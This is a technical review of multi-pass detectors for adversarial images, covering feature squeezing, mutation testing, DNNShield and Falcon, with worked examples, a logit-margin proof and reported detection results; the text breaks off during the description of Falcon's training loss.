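# Detecting Adversarial Inputs by Comparing Clean and Perturbed Inference Passes

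## How a multi-pass detector works, in outline

A multi-pass detector checks whether an input to a neural network classifier is adversarial, meaning that someone has altered it, usually slightly, to make the network give a wrong output. The detector runs the network on the input as received, runs it again with noise added to the input or to the network itself, and compares the two outputs. It treats a small difference as normal and a large one as a sign of attack. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the attacker's changes can be too small for a person to see.

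### From an input to probabilities

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for what the network has computed from an input x just before its final step. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative. The final step, a function called softmax, turns them into probabilities:

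$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Every probability lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest one.

A three-class classifier might produce the logits 3.40, 0.85 and 0 for an image. Their exponentials are about 30.0, 2.3 and 1, which add up to 33.3, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The confidence is the top probability, 0.90. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, 2.55.

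When confidence is near 100%, it barely changes as the logit margin grows. With a margin of 10, the runner-up has about 1/22,000 of the top class's probability, and with a margin of 70 its share is negligible. In a three-class problem, both cases round to a confidence of 100%. An attacker can therefore keep increasing the margin of a wrong answer long after the rounded confidence has stopped changing.

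### Adversarial inputs and three attacks

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, define an adversarial example as a misclassified input that an attacker has made by changing a correctly classified one by no more than some limit. The limit is a substitute for human judgment, because it is hard to write a formula for what looks unchanged to a person. It may cap the change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm), the number of changed pixels (L0) or the straight-line distance between the two images (L2). A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong class. By contrast, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, count every misclassified input as adversarial, so their detector is also meant to catch misclassified test images that nobody has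 altered.

Three attacks recur in tests of these detectors. All of them use the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's output.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. If a step takes the image outside the allowed range around the original, PGD moves it back inside. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) adds that PGD starts from a random point in that range and may restart several times.

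The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that puts an image x′ into a chosen class t. It minimises the distance from the original image plus a multiple of this term:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -k\right)$$

The term is positive as long as some other class beats t. It falls as t pulls ahead and reaches its minimum of −k once t leads every other class by k. The confidence setting k (Carlini and Wagner write κ) is the logit margin that the attacker wants. At k = 0 the search can end with an image that has barely changed class, and any further slight change may undo the result, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). A high k makes the error much harder to undo but adds some distortion. In *DNNShield*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) ran the attack on VGG16, a standard image classifier, and raised k from 10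 to 70. For one choice of target class, the average L2 distortion grew from 1.69 to 7.43, while the average confidence in the wrong class was 100.0% at both settings.

The elastic-net attack (EAD) comes from Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017). It keeps the Carlini-Wagner term, including k, and adds a penalty equal to β times the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Setting β to zero recovers the Carlini-Wagner attack. At each step, EAD resets any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value, so the changes are concentrated in fewer pixels.

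### One detection, step by step

Suppose the three-class classifier receives two images, one benign and one adversarial. The detector has no labels showing which is which.

The detector first runs the model on the image without noise, in the reference pass, and stores the probabilities. It then runs the model on the same image again, in the perturbed pass, to get a second set of probabilities. For this second pass, some detectors add noise to the pixels and others disturb the model. DNNShield, for instance, ignores a random part of the model's weights, and a larger part when the reference pass was more confident.

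| Input | Reference pass | Perturbed pass | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) | 1.40 |

The detector then reduces each pair of outputs to one number, the output distance. A common choice is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.20 for the benign image and 0.70 + 0.67 + 0.03 = 1.40 for the adversarial one. The L1 distance between two sets of probabilities ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the amount of probability that moved between classes. The noise therefore moved 10% of the benign image's probability and 70% of the adversarial image's. The usual explanation for such a gap is that adversarial inputs lie close to a boundary between classes.

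Finally, the detector compares the result with a threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, it passes the benign image and flags the adversarial one. Confidence on the reference pass alone would have been misleading, because it was higher for the adversarial image (0.95) than for the benign one (0.90).

A detector with a single threshold stops here. DNNShield and its forerunner, HASI, have an undecided band between two thresholds. If an image's distance falls in that band, as 0.80 might, the detector runs another perturbed pass and averages the distances, up to a limit of M passes.

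The simplest version of the procedure is still in use in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which adds Gaussian noise of a few percent to radiological images and compares the predictions before and after. The reasoning is that random noise pushes in no particular direction, so it should shift the prediction for an untouched image only slightly but disrupt a perturbation that an attacker has aimed at one outcome.

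### Counting the errors

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. If the threshold in the example drops from 1.0 to 0.15, the detector still catches the attack but also flags the benign image. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate. In *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) compare detection rates at a 5% false positive rate wherever a detector has an adjustable threshold.

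Even a 5% false positive rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 90% of those. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will flag 90 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 benign inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) allows detectors to be compared without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every adversarial input scores above every benign one. If two adversarial inputs have distances of 1.40 and 0.30, and two benign inputs have distances of 0.20 and 0.50, the adversarial input has the larger distance in three of the four adversarial-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones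 that nobody would deploy, a detector with a good AUROC can still perform badly at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Detecting an attack without undoing it

A system can also use noise for recovery, or correction, which is more ambitious than detection. If the noise moves an adversarial image back into its correct class, the system can use the answer from the perturbed pass. Several defences before HASI aimed for this.

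The three-class example shows that detection can succeed even when recovery fails. The output for the adversarial image went from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). If the true class is the second, the noise has recovered it, but if it is the third, recovery has failed because the new top class is also wrong. The detector flags the image in both cases, since the L1 distance is 1.40 either way. Recovery requires the output to land on one particular class, out of a thousand in ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, while detection requires only that the output change, even if the label stays the same.

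For DNNShield, Samavatian and colleagues tested several existing defences that make a model's arithmetic less exact or otherwise disturb it. They used adversarial images of increasing confidence, measured as the number of standard deviations between the highest logit and the average logit. Most of the defences worked fairly well against low-confidence attacks, but as confidence rose, the share of images they returned to the correct class fell below 20%. The team then used most of the same defences as crude detectors, flagging an image whenever the protected and unprotected models gave different labels. This worked much better on low-confidence attacks, but the detection rate still fell below 50% once confidence passed 8 standard deviations.

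Detection is therefore the easier task, but a fixed amount of noise does not make it reliable enough. DNNShield uses stronger noise for inputs that the model classifies more confidently, and it uses all the class probabilities instead of only the label. With those changes, it detected 84% to 96% of Carlini-Wagner images at k = 70 on VGG16, depending on the target class.

Shen and colleagues also describe limits to recovery. Their detector, Falcon, has a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, which filters out part of an attacker's noise. Classifying the rebuilt image directly may fail, they write, because a rebuilt adversarial image may still be adversarial and a rebuilt clean image may have lost details that the classifier needs. Falcon therefore uses the difference between the original image and its rebuilt version as a pattern for the noise in its perturbed pass.

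A drawback of detection is that the user gets no answer when an input is flagged, and somebody has to decide what happens to that input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects an adversarial input. They also note that the operator of an online service could use the flags to identify and block malicious clients.

### From feature squeezing to Falcon

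Today's detectors build on feature squeezing, introduced in 2017. Xu and colleagues reduced an image's colour depth or smoothed it, then compared the predictions before and after. Against attackers who did not know of the defence, they reported detection rates of 98% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 85% on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet, with around 5% false positives. In May 2018, *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* introduced repeated random changes to the input. That December, Wang and colleagues changed the network instead, counting how often slightly altered copies disagreed with the original label. They detected 96.4% of adversarial inputs on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, using an average of 74.1 and 86.1 altered copies per input. *HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) needed only a handful of passes, because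 it tied the noise to the confidence and stopped early on clear cases. DNNShield, published a year later by the same four people, describes the same design more fully and reports the same average detection rates on two standard classifiers, 86% on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50, so the two papers amount to one body of evidence. Falcon, from February 2026, uses a single perturbed pass and learns what noise to add to each image. Shen and colleagues also retested feature squeezing at 5% false positives, and it caught only 5% to 46% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 17% to 65% on ImageNet. Newer attacks can't fully explain the drop, because feature squeezing caught under 6% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10, and Xu and colleagues had tested against that attack in 2017. However, the retest left the rival detectors at their default settings. The latest work, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information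 Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), returns to the more basic question in its title.

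## Why adversarial inputs react more strongly to noise

The usual explanation is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per class, separated by decision boundaries. Many attacks try to change an image as little as possible, so they stop soon after it crosses a boundary, where noise can easily push it back. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to changes in the network instead of the image. A small random change to the network shifts the boundary a little, and an image close to the old boundary may end up on the other side of the new one.

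### Distance to a flat boundary

The simplest version of this idea has a flat boundary. Suppose an image lies at distance d from it, and the detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The chance of crossing is therefore

$$P(\text{cross}) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

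where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. At a distance of σ/10 the chance is 46%. At 3σ it is about 0.1%. Real boundaries curve, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that two-dimensional slices through image space looked much like this flat model near the images tested.

The model also explains why ordinary images keep their predicted class under random noise far larger than an attacker's change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the noise has a total length of about 388σ. It typically moves the image by only about σ in any one direction, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into the direction that alters the prediction.

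Wang and colleagues' measurements mostly fit this explanation. They produced 500 altered copies of each network by inverting the activation of randomly chosen neurons. At the highest alteration rate they tried, the average label change rate on MNIST was 3.9% for correctly classified images and between 28% and 59% for attacked ones, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 7.3% for correctly classified images, compared with 28% to 56% for attacked images. Unaltered test images that the network misclassified also had high rates, 33% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, so a high rate indicates a fragile prediction whether or not the image was attacked.

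Nearness to the boundary alone doesn't explain the MNIST results well. It would predict a higher rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises distortion, than for the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of fixed size without minimising the change. But Carlini-Wagner had the lowest rate of the five attacks (28%), while the fast gradient sign method reached 55%. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner did have the higher rate, though narrowly (41% against 36%).

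### Ordinary images are near boundaries too

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured the L2 distance from CIFAR-10 images to the nearest decision boundary. The distance averaged 0.37 for PGD images and 0.27 for natural ones. The natural images were more robust to noise even though they were slightly closer to a boundary.

Natural and adversarial images differ in how many directions lead to a different classification. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* that a gradient search changes a natural image's classification within a few steps, while random noise almost never does. The misclassified regions are close to the image, but they lie in so few directions that random noise misses them.

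Roth and colleagues averaged the network's probability for the true class over planes that contained the attack direction and a random one. The adversarial image sat in a narrow cone of the wrong class, with the true class on either side. It was also much closer to its original than to any other image. For PGD with a budget of 8/255 (no pixel value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255), the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image. Noise therefore tends to push the output back toward the true class. In their tests, noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class but never made it the highest, so noise could reveal these attacks but not correct the classification.

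*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measured the largest noise level σ at which at least 70% of an image's noisy copies keep the label. With VGG16 and photographs of goldfinches, the average σ was 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones, a thirteenfold difference. With AlexNet, an older network, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049. Along the straight line from a natural image to its adversarial version, the tolerated noise dropped right where the line crossed the boundary. Points at equal distances on either side of a flat boundary would tolerate the same noise, so the drop suggests that the boundary curves closely around the wrong class.

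The same study found an exception in very simple networks on MNIST, where adversarial images tolerated *more* noise than natural ones. In the most heavily regularised single-layer network, the figures were 12.22 for adversarial images and 1.92 for natural ones. Because such networks are hard to fool with a small change, the attack had to distort the image so much that it ended up far inside the wrong region.

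### Inputs deep in the wrong region

An attacker can also deliberately push an input well past the point where the label changes. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, this only requires a higher confidence setting k. PGD does it by default, because it doesn't stop once the label changes. *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021) found a corresponding pattern in the network's outputs. The network had low confidence in the wrong class after an attack with slight perturbations, and high confidence after PGD, which used larger ones.

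According to Samavatian and colleagues, noise that returns a barely misclassified image to its original class leaves a confidently misclassified one well inside the wrong region. Stronger noise might move it out, but would also disturb benign images that the model classifies with little confidence. To measure these effects, they ran 1,000 benign ImageNet images and 1,000 adversarial ones, from ten attacks or variants, through VGG16 eight times each under different noise. The L1 distance was generally larger for the adversarial images. For adversarial images classified with high confidence, however, it was large only under strong noise. Noise of the same strength produced a much smaller distance for benign images classified with high confidence. DNNShield relies on this difference when it scales noise to the model's confidence.

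Under weak noise, adversarial inputs can instead react less than clean ones. CLIP is a model that matches images with text by turning both into vectors of features. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that random noise of 1/255 or 4/255 moved the features of images attacked with PGD less than those of clean images, and calls this "false stability". Only stronger noise moved the attacked images' features substantially. In *FPT-Noise*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) use this effect to detect attacks. They measure how much further the features move at 32/255 than at 4/255, and this increase is larger for attacked images.

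*PASA* (2024) argues that, for high-dimensional images, benign inputs should generally be more sensitive than adversarial ones, because benign inputs lie near boundaries while adversarial inputs have already left the region where natural images occur. Roth and colleagues' distances agree that benign inputs lie near boundaries, but this doesn't imply greater sensitivity, since a boundary that is close in only a few directions rarely affects the response to random noise. Still, the CLIP results show that benign inputs can be more sensitive, at least for PGD and weak noise. Whether adversarial inputs react more strongly therefore depends on the combination of attack and noise.

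### What a change of label requires

Distance in image space is hard to measure, and the detector doesn't use it. The logits are easier to work with. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh prove an inequality about the logits that holds for every classifier and every image.

Write z for the logits from the reference pass and z′ for those from the perturbed pass. The difference Δ = z′ − z is the logit displacement, and its size ‖Δ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Let a be the class predicted in the reference pass and γ the logit margin. The claim is that the label can change only if

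$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

Suppose that the label does change. Then some other class b has caught up with a, so z′_b ≥ z′_a. Writing each new logit as the old one plus its displacement gives

$$z_b + \Delta_b \ge z_a + \Delta_a, \quad\text{so}\quad z_a - z_b \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a$$

The margin γ is a's lead over the next-highest class. Its lead over b is at least that large, so γ ≤ z_a − z_b, and therefore γ ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a. The right-hand side is at most |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|, which it reaches when b rises and a falls.

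It remains to compare this sum with the length of Δ. For any two numbers u and v, 2(u² + v²) − (u + v)² equals (u − v)², which is never negative. Hence u + v is at most √2 times the square root of u² + v². Taking u = |Δ_a| and v = |Δ_b| gives

$$\gamma \le |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The last step holds because ‖Δ‖ also counts the displacements of all the other classes, whose squares can only add to it.

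The logits 3.40, 0.85 and 0 have a margin of 2.55, so the displacement must have a length of at least 1.80 before the label can change. The displacement has exactly this minimum length when the top logit falls by 1.275 and the runner-up rises by 1.275, which makes them equal. For an adversarial image with a margin of 70, the displacement must be at least 49.5. The proof doesn't depend on where the second set of logits came from, so it applies to noise in the weights as well as noise in the pixels.

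The inequality works in one direction only. A large displacement does not guarantee a new label: if all the logits rise together, the probabilities don't change at all. But it does split the question in two. An input may lose its label because its margin is small, which is the boundary explanation in terms of logits, or because noise moves its logits unusually far. The reference pass already contains the margin. Only the displacement is new. (Kalita and Singh also derive from the inequality a certificate that lets a detector skip the extra passes.)

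### When another pass adds information

Two images can have the same logits, for example 3.40, 0.85 and 0, even though one is classified correctly and the other wrongly. If noise changes both sets of logits according to the same distribution, no number of perturbed passes will help tell the images apart, because the variation between passes doesn't depend on which image is misclassified.

Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. Suppose that, among images with the same reference logits, the displacements are statistically independent of whether the prediction is correct. Every score that a detector computes from the passes is a function of the reference logits and the displacements, so once the reference logits are known, the score adds no information about correctness. Ranking images by the probability that the prediction is correct gives the best possible AUROC. Under this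 condition, that probability depends only on the reference logits, so no score that includes the perturbed passes can do better than the best score that uses the reference logits alone. The same argument applies to distinguishing clean inputs from attacked ones.

Extra passes can therefore help only if noise shifts the logits of the two groups differently when their reference logits are the same. The cones that Roth and colleagues describe are a reason to expect this difference for attacked images, but there is no such reason for ordinary mistakes.

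### Ordinary mistakes

Kalita and Singh tested ordinary mistakes first. They applied six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (for pixel values from 0 to 1), a slight blur and JPEG compression at quality 75. Their consistency score averages two quantities. One is the share of the six changes that do not alter the label, and the other is 1 minus the average change in the top probability.

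The main comparison used four convolutional networks, the standard type for images, pretrained on ImageNet. Their weights stayed frozen, and only a new final layer was trained for each task. Each network was tested on three datasets of everyday images and one of retinal scans, with three random seeds and 1,000 test images per run. None of the images were adversarial. The goal was to rank correct predictions above wrong ones.

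Plain confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for the consistency score, which was lower in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. Counting label changes alone gave 0.700. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, counting label changes was no better than guessing (0.508), while the logit margin still reached 0.773. The gap between confidence and consistency was smaller for vision transformers (0.891 and 0.855) and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch (0.920 and 0.904).

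Kalita and Singh also tested the redundancy condition directly. They sorted each run's images into ten groups by margin and checked whether wrong predictions had larger displacements than correct ones within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, and the AUROC exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of 84 runs. Correctly and incorrectly classified images moved by about the same amount, so the margin, which was available from the reference pass, determined which labels changed.

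The average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image was the one score that beat confidence on the networks trained on CIFAR-10, at 0.939. This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares extra passes with the best possible use of the reference logits, because the top probability alone may not be the best use. Averaging over several views gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity.

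### Attacked images

Before running the attack experiment, Kalita and Singh wrote down their prediction that consistency would do better than confidence. They attacked 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD, using 500 images per run and three seeds. They did not design the attack to evade the detector; this report later discusses attackers who know about the detector and account for it. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean from attacked images, with low confidence or low consistency counting as suspicious.

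| Score | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, Gaussian noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Feature movement, all six changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The consistency score beat the confidence score in all 42 runs at every budget, but this comparison overstates its advantage. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score is highly informative but has the wrong sign. PGD made the networks more confident than they were on clean images, so a rule that treated very *high* confidence as suspicious would have scored 0.63, 0.90 and 0.98. At the two larger budgets, this rule would have beaten the consistency score without an extra pass. It would fail against attacks that leave confidence low, such as the slight perturbations in *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image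 Space*, and a defender doesn't know in advance which kind of attack to expect. Still, the gap between 0.83 and 0.37 does not show that the perturbed passes beat the best use of the reference logits.

The row for Gaussian noise matters most for multi-pass detectors, since many of them add this kind of noise. On its own, it was barely better than guessing at an attack budget of 2/255, and at 8/255 the attacked image was more stable in about 94% of pairs. This matches the false stability in the CLIP study, but in different networks and at a similar noise level (a standard deviation of 0.01 is about 2.6/255). It also fits the margin inequality, because a larger budget lets PGD build a larger margin, and the displacement from weak noise is then too small to overcome it.

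The other changes must therefore supply most of the signal. Kalita and Singh attribute this to smoothing partly removing the attacker's pattern instead of adding a random one. They found something similar in unattacked images with heavy random noise, where blur alone separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) instead slides a dark block across the image. Clean images largely kept their label and confidence wherever the block was, while adversarial ones were unstable.

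Feature movement, the best score in the table, measures how far the input to the network's last layer moves under the six changes. It includes movement too small to overcome the margin, which may be why its performance fell less as the attacks grew stronger.

An image may react to smoothing or compression even if it hasn't been attacked. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tried to recognise attacked images by how unstable several deepfake detectors' verdicts were. The signal from single detectors was weak and sometimes reversed. Combining 24 measurements worked far better, but the signal was confounded with the block patterns that JPEG compression leaves, so it couldn't identify attacks on images whose compression history was unknown.

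### The appeal to randomized smoothing

Samavatian and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why confident benign images should withstand stronger noise. They take it from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who study a classifier that decides by vote. It runs a network on many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the class that comes up most often. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that the network puts in the winning class and p_B the share for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote comes out the same for every altered version of the image within an L2 distance of

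$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. If there are two classes and the boundary is flat, R equals the distance d to the boundary. Nobody can compute the two shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from many noisy runs and use a cautious lower bound for p_A and upper bound for p_B.

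The values p_A and p_B are class frequencies over many noisy passes, and they can differ greatly from the softmax values of one clean pass. DNNShield treats them as the model's own class probabilities, so that high confidence means a large radius, and a large radius means that the image tolerates a lot of noise. In the three-class example from the outline, the benign image had top probabilities of 0.90 and 0.07, which would give a radius of 1.38σ. The adversarial image had 0.95 and 0.03, which would give 1.76σ. The detector could not work if this reading were right, because the adversarial image would tolerate more noise than the benign one, and a Carlini-Wagner image with a confidence of practically 100% would be nearly immune to noise.

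There are other mismatches. The guarantee covers the vote, and with p_A = 0.9 a single noisy pass still gives a different label one time in ten. The radius is how far an attacker can move the image with the vote guaranteed to stay the same, not how much random noise a single pass can tolerate. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise on the pixels, while DNNShield drops weights. A guarantee of this kind can use softmax values, as Cohen and colleagues note, but only after averaging them over the noisy copies.

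So the smoothing argument is a heuristic. Samavatian and colleagues' measurement on VGG16 is better support for scaling noise with confidence. Among confidently classified images, strong noise changed the model's output little for benign images and a lot for adversarial ones. The margin inequality explains why it takes strong noise to change the label of a confidently classified input. But it applies equally to benign and adversarial inputs, so it can't explain why the output changes less for benign ones.

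## Making the perturbed pass: where the noise goes and how much

A perturbed pass helps only if it moves the outputs of adversarial inputs further than those of benign ones. The noise therefore has to be strong enough to move the adversarial outputs without moving the benign ones as much. The designer can add noise to the image or to the model. Adding it to the image only requires submitting inputs and reading outputs, which even an outsider can do with a commercial service, but adding it to the model requires access to the weights (the numbers fixed in training) or to the activations (the values each layer passes to the next).

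### Feature squeezing's filters

Xu and colleagues simplify the image rather than adding noise in the ordinary sense. They reason that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess.

One of their filters reduces the colour depth. A standard image stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. To reduce this to i bits, the filter takes a value v between 0 and 1 and computes

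$$v' = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^i - 1)\,v\right)}{2^i - 1}$$

Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 levels. If an attacker changes a value from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.533 and the change disappears. But a change from 0.49 to 0.51 becomes a change from 0.467 to 0.533, more than three times as large. Rounding therefore removes most small changes and enlarges the few that cross a cutoff. At 1 bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.30 has no effect on pixels that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. This suits handwritten digits, since most of their pixels are close to pure black or white.

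The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, usually 2 by 2 pixels. A 2 by 2 window has two middle values, and the filter takes the larger. It never picks a pixel that is much brighter or darker than the other three, so it removes isolated changes.

Non-local means is a filter that averages each small patch of the image with similar patches from a larger area. In one setting, the patches are 3 by 3 pixels and the search area is 11 by 11. The averaging reduces noise that differs between patches and preserves the edges they share.

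The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that the model classified correctly after each filter. The Carlini-Wagner attacks were targeted. The last column shows results for the fast gradient sign method.

| Filter | Unaltered | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | Carlini-Wagner, L0 | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 5-bit colour | 94.55% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| 4-bit colour | 93.11% | 84% | 7% | 21% |
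| Median, 2 by 2 | 89.29% | 87% | 88% | 38% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 84% | 11% | 27% |

Reducing the colour depth does little against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels so much that rounding can't restore them. The median filter works well against these attacks but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by more than five points. None of the filters does well against the fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspect that its changes are too large for filters suited to small ones. Because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, Xu and colleagues' detector for colour images uses all three kinds of filter, with one perturbed pass for each.

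They also tested single filters as detectors, with each threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign images. On CIFAR-10, reducing the colour depth to 5 bits caught 31% of successful attacks. At 4 bits it caught 45%, at 3 bits 41%, and at 2 bits only 2%. The strongest filters failed because they also badly degraded benign images. At 1 bit, the threshold on the L1 distance had to be 1.9997, out of a maximum of 2, to stay within the 5% limit. The best strength depends on the kind of image, however. On MNIST, 1 bit was the best colour depth and caught 90%.

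Detection also depends on the classifier. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) applied the 2-by-2 median filter to a weaker CIFAR-10 network. It classified only 78.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.0% after filtering. The detector caught 95% of the attacks but also flagged 20% of benign images. They attribute the false alarms to the network, whose predictions were unstable for many ordinary images.

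### Gaussian noise and other changes to the image

Plain Gaussian noise has only one setting, its standard deviation. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, the radiology study, the best setting was 0.03 for pixel values between 0 and 1, three times the largest pixel change in the study's example attack. The right strength depends on the model and the task. Stronger noise, with a higher threshold to match, caught more attacks but also flagged more clean images.

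The study attributes the effect to the noise neutralising the attacker's perturbation. As evidence, it reports how similar images are before and after the noise is added, where identical images score 1. A clean image scored 0.837, while the perturbation on its own scored 0.137. These scores show that the noise is large relative to the perturbation, but the noise does not remove the perturbation, which is still fully present in the noisy image. The prediction changes because the noise moves the image to a different point in input space, where the classifier may give a different answer.

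In that study, Gaussian noise detected 94.8% of attacks with 3.0% false positives, on average. Its classifiers chose between only two classes, such as healthy and diseased. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Shen and colleagues caught only about half of the attacks when they replaced Falcon's own pattern with Gaussian noise.

Other detectors change a picture but leave its content recognisable. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* uses six mild changes of this kind, only one of which is random noise. *AEGIS* (2026) randomly combines changes from a similar list: horizontal flips, slight warps, brightness changes, motion blur, cut-out regions and JPEG compression. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* uses a sliding block to hide a different part of the image in each pass.

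### Falcon's learned noise

Shen and colleagues object to Gaussian noise because it covers the whole image, including the parts that the classification depends on. In their example, Gaussian noise changed a model's label for a photograph from "soccer" to "spotlight". The label stayed "soccer" when they added noise of the same magnitude only outside the important region.

They define an image's tolerance as the greatest noise strength at which it keeps its label. Detection is possible if a clean image has a higher tolerance than its adversarial version, because any strength between the two changes only the adversarial label. In another example, the clean image kept the label "soccer" up to a strength of about 2.4. The adversarial version was labelled "golf", and its label changed to "spotlight" at 0.1, so the noise revealed the attack but did not restore the correct label, "soccer".

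The tolerance depends on the direction of the noise as well as the distance to the boundary. Let d be the shortest step from an image to a flat boundary, and let the detector add a noise pattern n multiplied by a strength σ. The image reaches the boundary when the part of σn that points along d is as long as d itself. The tolerance is therefore

$$\sigma_{\max} = \frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{n \cdot d}$$

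provided that n points at least partly towards the boundary. A good pattern would point mostly along the boundary for a clean image, so that n · d is small, and more directly at it for an adversarial one. Falcon can't calculate d, because it sees only the labels and confidence scores that the service returns. It has two generators, both trained on clean images alone, that are meant to approximate such a pattern and choose its strength.

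The first generator makes the pattern n. One network compresses the image into a much smaller representation, and a second rebuilds the image from it. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The rebuilt image keeps the main structures but loses some fine detail, mostly around edges and textures, and n is the difference between the original and rebuilt images. For a clean image, n should largely spare the structures that the classifier relies on. For an adversarial image, n should also contain part of the attacker's perturbation, because compression filters some of it out. The generator has no information about which regions matter to the classifier, so the method assumes that those regions survive compression.

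If the pattern is the rebuilt image minus the original, adding it at strength 1 gives exactly the rebuilt image. In that case, Falcon is close to feature squeezing with a learned filter and an adjustable strength.

The second generator is a small network that takes the pattern and returns the strength σ. Its training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma} + 0.1\,\lVert x_n - x\rVert$$

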